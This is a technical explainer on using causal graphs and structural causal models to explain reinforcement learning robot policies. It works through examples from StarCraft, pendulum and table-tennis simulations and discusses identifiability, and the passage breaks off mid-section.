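# Causal graph explanations of robot policies: from one simulated agent to many agents and physical robots

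## What is a causal graph explanation of a robot policy?

A causal graph explanation of a robot policy uses a diagram of causes and effects to explain why a learned controller acts as it does, or why it fails. The policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. It is usually a trained neural network, and an engineer who reads its weights learns almost nothing about why, for example, the robot swerved. A causal graph uses variables that people ask about, such as obstacles, speed and battery charge. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while the others stay fixed. The explanation also includes predictions of what would happen if someone changed one of these variables.

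Some questions about a robot's behavior are harder to answer than others. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in autonomous robots, places "What are you going to do?" and "Why are you going to do it?" on the same level, because a robot can answer both from its present plan. "Why did you do this instead of that?" is harder because it concerns an alternative that never happened. Most everyday why-questions imply such an alternative.

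### States, actions and the policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. RL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state *s*, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and everything near it. The agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every time step of delay.

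Robots rarely observe the full state. For example, a single camera frame does not show whether a forklift is moving or parked. The policy must then work from a partial observation, and the task becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

This formalism gives the odds of the next state after each action. It treats the state as one block, though, so it leaves open which part of the state the policy responded to, and it has no means of asking what would have happened on one particular run. For those questions researchers use a structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it (the noise), a probability distribution over the noise, and one function for each inside variable,

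V = f(parents of V, noise of V).

We can draw the set of equations as a causal graph, with an arrow from each parent to V. Each function represents a separate mechanism, which changes only if someone intervenes on it.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), explains that any partially observable decision process can be rewritten as an SCM. States, observations, actions and rewards become the SCM's internal variables, and all the randomness moves into the noise terms, so the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and the noise. However, more than one SCM can fit the same process.

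An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. This removes the arrows into X and leaves every other equation unchanged. A soft intervention instead replaces the equation with a different rule and keeps the arrows. Deng and colleagues treat choosing a policy as a soft intervention, since the action still depends on the state.

### Seeing a slow robot and slowing a robot

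In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot's log shows that the battery tends to drain more on slow runs. Obstacles slow the robot down, and they also drain the battery directly because the robot has to steer around them. Obstacles are therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and effect.

Suppose that at slow speed the probability of high drain is 0.8 with an obstacle and 0.3 without one. Obstacles are present in 75% of slow runs but in only 30% of all runs. Somebody who *sees* a slow run should expect high drain with probability

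P(high drain | slow) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675.

Somebody who *makes* the robot go slowly on every run, whatever lies ahead, gets

P(high drain | do(slow)) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.45.

The two sums differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of obstacles among slow runs, while the second uses their share among all runs, because a speed limit imposed from outside carries no information about obstacles. The second sum is a case of the adjustment formula, Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z), where *z* runs over the values of the confounder (Pearl, 2019, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*).

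The effect of slowing down is the difference between 0.45 and the same sum calculated at normal speed. The calculation requires a log that records obstacles, and it assumes that obstacles are the only common cause. We cannot check this assumption from the data because, as Pearl points out, a graph that joins all three variables to one another implies no testable independence. The answer therefore depends on the arrows that the analyst drew.

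It is easy to mistake correlation for causation in robot logs, because a competent controller chooses its actions in response to its situation. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a medical example. Doctors prescribe aggressive treatment to patients they sense are gravely ill, so the records link the treatment to bad outcomes even where it helps. Similarly, a cautious robot brakes in dangerous places, so its log will link braking to collisions.

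### What would have happened on this run

A counterfactual is a claim about a particular past episode. Pearl ranks counterfactuals (imagining) above interventions (doing), and interventions above associations (seeing). Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undecided. Answering those questions also requires assumptions about the causal structure.

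Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the noise from what happened, change the variable in question, and predict with the noise held at its inferred value. Suppose the energy that the delivery robot uses on a run, in watt-hours, follows

E = 20 + 15 × obstacle + 10 × slow + U,

where "obstacle" and "slow" are each 0 or 1 and the noise U averages zero, independently of obstacles. On Tuesday the robot met an obstacle, went slowly and used 52 watt-hours. What would it have used at normal speed?

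1. Infer the noise. The equation without U gives 45, so on this run U was 7. Perhaps a tyre was soft.
2. Change the action. Set "slow" to 0.
3. Predict. With the obstacle and the soft tyre still in place, E = 20 + 15 + 0 + 7 = 42.

If the robot drove at normal speed on all runs, it would use 20 + 15 × 0.30 = 24.5 watt-hours on average. This is the answer to the intervention question, and an operator needs it to set a speed limit for the fleet. An operator who wants to know about Tuesday needs the earlier figure of 42.

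The first step worked cleanly because the noise was added at the end. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) make the same assumption in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* for the policies they explain. When one observation fits several noise values, they propose averaging the prediction over those values.

### Why did the robot stop?

"The causal graph of a robot" can refer to the environment's dynamics, the policy's dependence on its inputs, or the closed loop in which the policy and the environment act on each other. Such a graph might be used to explain, for example, why a warehouse robot stopped when a person stepped out from behind a shelf.

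A graph of the dynamics shows the effects of a command but not why the policy issued it. For example, it can show that the robot stopped because the command cut the motor torque and the floor gave enough grip, and that the same command would have let it slide further on a wet floor.

A graph of the policy traces the robot's stop to a laser scanner reading of 0.7 metres, because the policy commands a halt at any reading below one metre. The colour of the shelf made no difference. The robot would also have halted if nobody had been there and a smear on the scanner had produced the same reading.

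The closed-loop graph also includes earlier causes. Two seconds earlier, the policy took the corner at full speed, which brought the robot within a metre of the person. If it had slowed at the corner, it would have passed behind her without halting. Neither of the other graphs contains this explanation, because it links an action, through its effect on the world, to a later observation and a later action.

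All three answers can be true of the same halt. They behave differently when someone retrains the policy, as one line of algebra shows:

P(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

A log of states shows the left side, which mixes the policy with the dynamics. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states formally that different policies generally give different distributions of the next state, while the transition given both state and action stays the same. A graph fitted to logged states alone therefore describes the robot under one policy, and may be wrong after a software update changes that policy.

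Published causal graphs differ in whether their arrows describe the policy, the environment, or both. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on the policy, separating the factors of a state that cause the action from those the agent merely observes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) focuses on the environment, arguing that a policy alone cannot answer a "why not?" question because the answer depends on what the other action would have led to. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows both in one diagram, with solid arrows for the environment and dotted ones for the policy. Wang and colleagues also show both, and add arrows between parts of the state at the same moment. In their simulated irrigation task, humidity affects crop weight, and both affect how much the policy waters. Before trusting any such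 graph, a reader needs to know which arrows would still hold if the policy changed.

### Surrogates and the network's own computation

A graph can describe the policy's behaviour correctly without describing the network inside. Many explanations rely on a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, fitted to the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' action equation is also a surrogate. They learn it by regression from logged states and actions, although they assume that the policy itself is available.

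A surrogate may match the policy only on the situations in the log. If everybody in the warehouse walks at the same pace, the rules "halt below one metre" and "halt when contact is less than a second away" may fit the log equally well but predict different actions when someone runs. Even a surrogate that matched the policy on every possible input would not show how the network computes its actions, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. A claim about that computation has to name parts of the network, and testing it requires altering those parts and observing the effect on the action. A good surrogate is enough to predict when the robot will halt, but it does not support the claim that the network "recognises people".

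### Saliency maps and feature attribution

The older and more common way to explain a neural policy is feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the output. For images, these scores form a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that matter most to the network's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps for RL agents and found 46 claims based on them in 11 papers. Forty of these claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

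Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular interpretation of one saliency map. In the Atari game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A trained agent's saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim for such tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and, in another test, mirrored the whole scene. The highlighted region did not follow the tunnel as that interpretation predicts. The tests covered one kind of trained agent in a deterministic game, which is very different from a robot, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead. They do show that a natural interpretation of a map can be wrong and that an experiment can reveal the error.

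Researchers disagree about what these methods lack. Wang and colleagues call them associational. Atrey and colleagues describe a saliency map as an intervention that sets pixels directly, which seems the better description. They argue that blurring a patch yields an image that no state of the game could produce, so the network's response to it may mean little. They propose changing the state of the game instead and having the game render the image.

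An example from Wang and colleagues supports this view. A simulated car accelerates as hard as it can and then brakes as hard as it can, and the policy chooses between the two based on the distance left to the goal. A saliency method would give the distance already travelled a score of zero throughout. The causal method gives it a score that peaks at about 0.5 around the moment of braking, because its graph has an arrow from distance travelled to distance left. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for questions about the car in the world. But zero is the correct score for distance travelled as an input to the policy, because a fault in that reading would not change the action if the reading of distance left stayed intact. The two scores belong to different graphs, and the 0.5 depends on an arrow that the researchers supplied between two quantities that both follow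 from the car's position.

Wang and colleagues tested their method only in small simulations, including Blackjack and a lunar lander game. They name image inputs as a limitation, which matters for physical robots because most have cameras.

### What many agents and real hardware require

Standard causal estimates assume that what happens to one unit does not depend on the treatment that other units receive, an assumption that Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, list among the usual ones. Two robots in one aisle violate it. The graph then needs observations and actions for each robot, and arrows for the routes by which one affects the other. It also has to record whose policy each arrow belongs to. Suppose both robots see the same state and choose their actions independently. From the first robot's side, the transition probability is

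P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ_{a₂} π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

so the second robot's policy sits inside what looks like fixed dynamics. Retrain the second robot, and the first robot's "environment" changes although nobody has touched the building.

A simulator lets an experimenter set any variable, log the complete state, and rerun an episode with the same noise and a different action. An episode on a physical robot can't be rerun this way, and the log contains only what the sensors recorded. A causal graph for a physical robot must separate the true distance to a person from the scanner's reading of it, and must account for the delay between a command and the motion. It must also include unmeasured causes, such as tyre wear and floor grip. If the graph's arrows came from a simulator, someone has to check that they still hold on the robot.

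## How are causal graphs built for a single agent in simulation?

Most work on causal graphs of trained agents began in simulators, where researchers can log every variable and run an episode as often as they like. In 2019, an expert who knew the task supplied the graph's arrows. Later methods found them with statistical tests on logged behaviour, and the newest method disturbs the agent's actions and records how the reward changes. Researchers have since moved on from expert graphs and logs, but the weaknesses of those approaches help explain why the newest method disturbs an agent millions of times.

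### A graph drawn by an expert

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced the *action influence model*, an SCM in which every arrow is labelled with an action. Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains soldiers and attacks an opponent. They reduced the game to four actions and nine state variables.

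An ordinary SCM has one equation per variable. An action influence model has a separate equation for each action that can change the variable. For example, the number of allied units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a marine (a foot soldier):

allied units = F_train marine(supply depots, barracks).

Under the other three actions those arrows are absent. Building and using the model takes four steps.

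1. An expert draws the graph, with the action that activates each arrow. The variables at the ends of the chains stand for rewards. In the StarCraft graph these are the enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.
2. While the agent trains, the program stores each state, action, reward and next state. It fits a regression for each equation, using only the time steps on which the agent took the matching action.
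3. To answer "Why did you do A?", the program follows the arrows from A to the rewards. A full chain can be too long to read, so it keeps the variable that A changes directly, the rewards, and the variables one arrow before the rewards.
4. To answer "Why not B?", the program also traces the chain for B. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which B would have been the right choice, and reports where they differ from the actual state.

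Suppose an agent with 12 workers, one supply depot and two barracks builds another supply depot, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the one existing depot with the three that would have made building barracks sensible. It uses this comparison to fill in a template that leaves out both numbers: building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

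Besides running a study with human participants, Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action in six simulated tasks. For each equation, the program computed the gap between a variable's current value and its predicted next value, then chose the action attached to the largest gap. They assumed that a well-trained agent takes the action that does most to correct the state. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged walker and the most robot-like of the six tasks. The model cannot handle the walker's continuous actions accurately because it needs a separate set of equations for each action.

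A deeper problem is that the prediction rule assumes a competent agent. If the agent had learned a bad habit, the model would still produce a plausible reason for each action, because its equations describe how actions affect the game rather than how the policy chooses them.

### Adding the policy and the action that comes next

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers acknowledged that their earlier explanations give the merits of an action, not the agent's reasons for choosing it. They kept the expert's graph and added two learned parts.

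One addition is a surrogate for the policy, a decision tree trained on logged states and actions to imitate the agent. The tree can have no more leaves than there are actions, so that paths through it stay short. To explain an action, the program takes the variables that the tree checks on the way to that action and drops any that are not on the action's causal chain in the expert's graph.

For a "why not" question, the program changes the state slightly until the tree switches to the other action. In one StarCraft example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The tree's threshold is two barracks, so the program lowers the count to 1.99, and the tree chooses to build barracks. The explanation then contrasts 3 with 1.99. A count of 1.99 is impossible in the game, but it shows where the tree's decision boundary is, which the older equations could not show.

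The other addition is a prediction of a later action that the current one makes possible. People often explain an event by something that enabled it. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes, and the next day someone slips on the ice. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In StarCraft, an agent cannot train marines until it has built barracks. The enabled action is called "distal" because it is further off in time. A small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The program includes this prediction in its explanation only if the action lies on the causal chain of the current one.

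Suppose the agent trains a marine and a user asks why it did not build barracks. An action influence model produces the explanation that training a marine is more desirable because it adds allied units, which serves the goal of destroying units and buildings. The distal version adds that the number of allied units is below an optimal 18 and that training a marine enables an attack. The link to the attack improves the explanation. The 18 is odd because the paper's account of this example gives 10 as the actual number of units and 5 as the contrasting one.

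The following table gives the percentage of next actions each model predicted correctly. For the action influence models, it shows the best of three kinds of regression.

| Simulated task | Action influence model | Decision tree of the distal model |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi (carry passengers on a grid) | 74.2 | 82.4 |
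| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker (walk on two legs) | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II (reduced version) | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The tree was the most accurate model in every environment, though only narrowly in LunarLander. It also had an easier task, because the researchers trained it to imitate the agent's choices, while they trained the regressions to predict game variables and then had to infer the choice from those predictions. Removing the limit on the tree's size improved accuracy little, and in StarCraft accuracy fell to 86.0%.

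The tree makes its predictions without the graph, so these percentages are not evidence for the causal part of the explanation. They would have been the same if half the graph's arrows had been reversed. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs for all six tasks by hand and acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains.

### Finding the arrows in the agent's own log

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, dispensed with the expert. Their method takes a log of transitions and a list of named variables, and it finds the arrows with conditional independence tests. Two quantities are conditionally independent if, once certain other quantities are known, learning one gives no further information about the other. The method draws an arrow from a current variable or action u to a next-step variable v exactly when

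u and v are still dependent, given all the other current variables and actions.

The condition matters because a policy creates correlations of its own. A StarCraft agent builds more supply depots as a match goes on, so the game clock and the number of depots rise together. But once we know the current number of depots and the action, the clock doesn't help us predict the next number of depots, so the test leaves out the arrow from the clock to the depots.

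Yu and colleagues prove that this rule gives a unique set of arrows under two assumptions. The next-step variables must arise independently of one another, given the current state and action. The data must also satisfy the faithfulness assumption, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing path in the graph rather than a numerical coincidence. They also prove that logs from different policies give the same arrows, as long as these assumptions hold for each policy, so the graph should stay the same after the agent is retrained.

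The graph so far covers all actions at once, which is too much for explaining a single one. To thin it out, the researchers train a neural network for each next-step variable, with an attention mechanism that gives each input a weight. The weight of state variable *i* is

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k · q)),

where k_i is a learned vector belonging to the variable, q is a vector computed from the action, and the sum runs over the parents that are state variables. The 1 in the denominator leaves a share for the action itself. Since q depends only on the action, so do the weights. Removing every arrow whose weight falls below a threshold leaves a graph for that action, in effect an action influence model that nobody had to draw. It also works for continuous actions, because the network can compute q for any throttle setting.

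To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead with the learned model and the agent's policy, joins the graphs of those steps, and keeps the paths that lead to a reward. One of the test tasks was Build-Marine, a small StarCraft game with a reward of 1 for each new marine. When the agent builds supply depots, the full explanation goes as follows:

- at once, supply depots rise from 7 to 11 and money falls from 505 to 330
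- after two steps, barracks rise from 1 to 3
- after three steps, barracks rise from 3 to 6
- after four steps, marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6.

The short version keeps only the last line. In a lunar lander with continuous throttles, the causal chain is similar: the engines affect the craft's velocities, which in turn affect its tilt and its distance from the landing site.

To measure how accurate the arrows are, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and known equations, designed to produce many misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies correctly. Running the tests separately for each action gave 97.0%, because each action then had less data. Using attention alone, with every possible arrow left in, gave 90.0%. In Build-Marine, the attention-only version put a weight of about 0.78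 on the game clock as a cause of the number of depots. In effect, it explained that there were now four depots because the time was 140. A high attention weight therefore does not necessarily indicate a cause.

The researchers also trained agents by having them practise on the causal model's predictions. Across four tasks, the agents learned nearly as well with its sparser graph as with models that kept every connection.

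The method's main weakness shows up in the Build-Marine graph, which has no arrow from workers to money, even though workers in StarCraft gather the minerals that pay for everything else. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent, which explored too little with extra workers for the log to contain evidence of the link. The theorem about policies doesn't prevent this error, because it concerns the true probabilities and a test has only a finite log to work from.

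Similarly, the method found no causes for the lander variable that records whether the craft has come to rest. Yu and colleagues say that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover them, which seems right. But they also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. That doesn't follow, because a missing arrow can mean either that there is no influence or that there is no evidence of one, and the explanation looks the same in both cases.

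Even a perfect version would still be a graph of the environment, since the policy enters only when the program simulates future steps.

### Disturbing the actions

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead ask why some of a policy's episodes succeed and others fail. Their method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, compresses a whole episode into a graph with one arrow, from a cause Z to an outcome Y. It extends a linear method that Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) developed in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* to explain complicated scientific simulations. Neither method requires knowing the causal relations among the detailed variables, but both require shifting some of those variables and rerunning the simulation.

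The data come from an experiment on the trained agent. Whenever the policy selects an action A_t, the simulator executes A_t + δA_t instead, where δA_t is a small random shift drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The episode continues from the resulting state, and the policy selects later actions as usual. Because the shifts are random, they have no common cause with the reward, unlike a cautious robot's braking.

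The shifts must be large enough to affect the reward but small enough to leave the policy's behaviour recognisable. Kekić and colleagues chose the size at which performance just began to drop. For each policy, they drew 100,000 patterns of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each, for a total of ten million episodes.

Three quantities then summarise each episode:

- Y is the total reward over the part of the episode under study.
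- Z = τ(states, actions) is a single number computed from everything that the agent and the environment did.
- ω(shifts) is a single number computed from the pattern of shifts, and it gives the amount by which that pattern should move Z.

The program must learn the maps τ and ω and a small causal model in which Y equals αZ plus a constant and normally distributed noise. The shifts may affect Y only through Z.

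A pair of maps, τ and ω, is good if the full simulator and the small model give matching values of Z and Y when the actions are shifted. The check is to shift the actions in the simulator, run the episodes, compute Z and Y from the results, and compare them with what the small model predicts from ω(shifts). Suppose, as a made-up example, that a pattern of shifts has ω = −2 and that α = 3. The small model then predicts that the pattern lowers Z by 2 and the reward by 6, on average. If the reward drops by about 6 on average over 100 simulated episodes with that pattern, the maps are consistent for this pattern. If it drops by 1, something is wrong with τ, ω or α.

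The consistency loss averages this mismatch over all patterns of shifts *i*:

L_cons = E_i [ D( P_simulator(Y, Z | i) ‖ P_small model(Y, Z | ω(i)) ) ].

D measures how far apart the two distributions are. To simplify the computation, the method treats the simulator's distribution as normal, so D depends only on the averages and variances of Y and Z and the correlation between them. A flexible τ can therefore make D small by producing a Z that has the right average and variance but several peaks. To prevent this, Kekić and colleagues add a second term that penalises any departure of Z from a normal distribution.

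For the agents, τ is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each time step, because an arbitrary neural network would be another black box. Each contribution is a smooth curve over the variable's possible values. Each variable's contributions can be drawn as a heat map, with time on one axis, the variable's value on the other, and colour showing whether that value at that time raises or lowers Z.

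A sum of separate contributions is easy to read, but it cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as a fast swing that does harm only when the racket is low.

The one-arrow graph describes the closed loop of policy and environment. A shift at one moment changes later states, the policy's reactions to them, and the resulting reward, and Z must account for all of these changes. Because they depend on the policy, retraining it requires repeating the experiment.

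### When is the summary unique?

With flexible maps there is a danger that many different definitions of Z fit equally well, in which case the heat maps would mean little. Kekić and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for this. Write X₁ for all the states and actions in an episode and X₀ for the rewards. The detailed system must have the form

X₁ = f₁(X₁) + U₁ + i

X₀ = f₀(X₀, X₁) + U₀,

where each variable depends on its causes through f₁ or f₀, U₁ and U₀ are independent noise, and *i* is the vector of shifts. The proposition adds further conditions. The noise U₁ must have a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which a normal distribution satisfies. The effect α of Z on Y must not be zero. Finally, the two routes must agree exactly for every possible vector of shifts. If some pair of maps achieves this, it is the only one, apart from a change of scale or an added constant.

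For the proof, suppose that two maps, τ and τ′, both agree exactly. For every shift of the noise distribution, α times the average of Z must match the average reward up to a constant, so once the constant is removed, τ and τ′ have the same average and their difference averages zero. Taken over all shifts, these averages are the convolution of the noise density with the difference. A Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product of two factors, one from the noise and one from the difference. The product is zero everywhere and the noise factor is never zero, so the factor from the difference must be zero everywhere. The difference itself is therefore zero, and the maps are the same.

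For a real policy, exact agreement may be impossible, and the proposition does not guarantee it. Kekić and colleagues describe a family of systems where exact agreement is possible, and they tested the method on ten random members, each with nine causes and one target. Training brought the loss close to zero and recovered the known answer. These tests used ordinary neural networks for the maps rather than the readable sums.

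The experiments on agents depart further from the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires shifts of every size to every state and action variable, but the experiments shifted only the actions, and only by small amounts. The proof also requires noise in every variable, and a simulator with deterministic physics has none in its state transitions. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, conjecturing that when the shifts leave out some range of values, infinitely many maps can bring the consistency loss to zero. The bell-curve penalty is a practical remedy, and in the artificial systems it helped most when the shifts were small relative to the noise. The uniqueness result is therefore a reason to think the method has a definite target, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular heat map without checking it.

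### A lopsided pendulum and an early swing

The researchers first studied agents that had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so a policy has to build momentum by swinging it back and forth. An episode lasts 200 steps. The researchers shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and took the reward over the rest of the episode as Y.

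In the heat maps for Policy A, episodes where the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise tended to have higher rewards than episodes where it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. Average rewards for the two starting sides confirmed the difference, with very small standard errors. The task is symmetric and the starting positions are random, so the bias must come from the policy.

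This result is convincing, though slightly disappointing. The shifts changed only the torque, so the evidence about the starting side comes from the random starts, and sorting the rewards by starting side would have shown the same thing. But someone would have had to think of that comparison, and the method identified it without being told to look for it.

For Policy B, the evidence came from the map of shifts, which indicated that more torque in the negative direction would raise the reward. The episodes showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to get it back up. The older linear method also found the torque problem in Policy B, but it missed the left-right difference in Policy A. A linear map can only indicate whether higher values of a variable at a given moment are better or worse on average,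 so it cannot pick out two separate groups of good and bad trajectories.

The other test used a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The simulation is modeled on a real machine, and eight artificial muscles driven by air pressure move the arm. The policy adjusts the pressures to return balls to a target point on the far side of the table. The reward comes at the end of the episode and depends on where the ball lands or, if the racket misses the ball, on how close it came.

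The clearest pattern was in the joint that does most of the swinging. Reward was high when the arm drew back before the ball arrived and swung forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. The maps also indicated that balls were harder to return when they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net.

To check this, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner. That fits the heat maps for two other joints, which indicate that holding the racket fairly high and far out around contact is better.

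The plot supports the claims about where the racket should be, but not about the timing of the swing. The random shifts varied the timing somewhat, but the policy also reacts to the ball, so some of the early swings may be responses to balls that were difficult anyway. A direct test, which is easy to run in a simulator, would launch the same balls again, delay the swing by a few steps, and count the returns.

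### What each method needs

The choice among these methods depends mostly on what an engineer has available. An action influence model requires an expert who can draw the graph and an agent with a short list of discrete actions. Distal explanations require the same graph, plus enough logged behaviour to train the tree and the recurrent network. The causal world model needs no expert and works with continuous actions, but its log must come from an agent that has tried a wide range of behaviour. Targeted causal reduction needs neither a graph nor a varied log, because it creates variation by disturbing the agent, but the engineer must be allowed to do this over a great many episodes. Collecting those episodes took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for the simulated table-tennis arm, whose ten million disturbed rallies would be impossible to play on a physical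 arm.

Targeted causal reduction also suits continuous actions best, because a motor command can be shifted by a small amount, unlike a choice between "build" and "attack". For discrete actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest perturbing the probabilities from which the policy samples, but they did not try it.

All four methods need named variables. Yu and colleagues reduced StarCraft's hundreds of observations to six before testing, and they list the need for named variables as a weakness. Kekić and colleagues replaced the pendulum's coordinates with its angle because the angle is easier to interpret. They say that if a policy works from camera images, another program may first have to divide the picture into objects, and any mistake it makes would carry over into the explanation.

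## When do the data determine the right explanation?

With a more varied log, Yu and colleagues' tests would probably have detected the arrow from workers to money that they missed. More data cannot resolve other gaps, because two different explanations predict exactly the same data. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. A graph's arrows may or may not be identifiable, and counterfactuals may not be identifiable even when we know every arrow and every probability.

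### Graphs that predict the same data

Suppose a warehouse robot's log records how many obstacles it detected on each run, its average speed and its energy use. Detections and energy use are correlated, but among runs at the same speed the correlation disappears. Two explanations come to mind:

- The robot slows down for obstacles, and its speed determines its energy use. This is a chain: detections → speed → energy.
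- The scanner picks up more obstacles when the robot moves slowly, and speed also determines energy use. This is a fork: detections ← speed → energy.

The two graphs imply different effects of covering half of the scanner. In the chain, the robot would speed up and its energy use would change, while in the fork only the count of obstacles would change. But we can't tell from the log which graph is right, because in both graphs detections and energy use are dependent overall and independent once we know the speed.

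A collider, a variable where two arrows meet, produces a different pattern in the data. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two causes are independent until the analyst holds their common effect fixed. For example, if obstacles and a low battery both slow the robot, they may be unrelated over all runs. Among slow runs, though, an obstacle is more likely when the battery is full, because something must have slowed the robot. Similarly, an engineer who studies only failed runs can create a false link between causes of failure.

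Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders (variables with arrows from two others) whose two parents are not connected to each other. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, note that observational data can identify a graph only up to its equivalence class.

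Getting even that far takes two assumptions. The first, the Markov condition, requires the graph to contain every common cause, so that the remaining influences on each variable are independent. The second is faithfulness, which Yu and colleagues also needed. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums them up, respectively, as "no correlation without causation" and "no causation without correlation".

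Time stamps remove much of the ambiguity, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. Yu and colleagues relied on this when they allowed arrows only from current variables to next-step variables. But time order doesn't help when cause and effect have the same time stamp, as they will if a robot logs once a second and brakes within 20 milliseconds of a detection.

Slow logging can even remove a relation from the data. Kennaway simulated a randomly varying voltage across a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. With short sampling intervals, a plot of voltage against current showed smooth curves. When the intervals were longer than the time over which the voltage stayed related to its earlier values, the plot was a shapeless cloud, and no measure of dependence could recover the link.

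### When the action always follows the state

Time order is also little help if the action never varies independently of the state. Consider a robot that tries to stay on a painted line. Its state s is its distance from the line, and its policy always steers by a = −s. The next state is

s′ = αs + βa + noise,

where α is the share of an error that persists by itself, β is the strength of the steering, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Putting the policy into the equation gives

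s′ = (α − β)s + noise.

The log therefore determines only the difference α − β. The values α = 1 and β = 0.5 fit exactly as well as α = 0.5 and β = 0, since both give 0.5. In the first case steering halves the error at each step, while in the second steering does nothing and the error halves by itself. Switching the steering off would distinguish the two cases. With α = 1, the robot would typically be a full unit from the line after 100 steps, while with α = 0.5 it would stay within about 0.12.

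Conditional independence tests fail here because the data violate faithfulness. Once we know either s or the action, the other adds no information about s′. Yu and colleagues' rule would therefore omit both arrows into s′, although s′ must depend on at least one of the two.

The remedy is to add a random shift δ to each action, so that a = −s + δ and

s′ = (α − β)s + βδ + noise.

Because δ is independent of s, a regression of s′ on s and δ isolates β. If the shifts are as large as the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of β after 400 steps is

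0.1 / (0.1 × √400) = 0.05.

A true β of 0.5 would then lie ten standard errors from zero. Shifts a tenth as large need 40,000 steps for the same precision. Kekić and colleagues shift actions for the same reason, and their uniqueness result for the one-arrow summary depends on such variation.

Retraining the policy can also help distinguish the explanations. Under a new policy a = −0.5s, the log determines α − 0.5β, which is 0.75 if the steering works and 0.5 if it does nothing. Logs from before and after the update can therefore be combined to identify the right explanation, which neither log is enough to do alone, provided that the robot's dynamics stayed the same.

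### Cruise control and the faithfulness assumption

A good controller makes the effect of its actions hard to detect in logged data, even when those actions vary a lot. A car's cruise control opens the throttle on climbs and closes it on descents, so the throttle moves constantly while the speed hardly changes. The two are almost uncorrelated in the log, although the throttle affects the speed.

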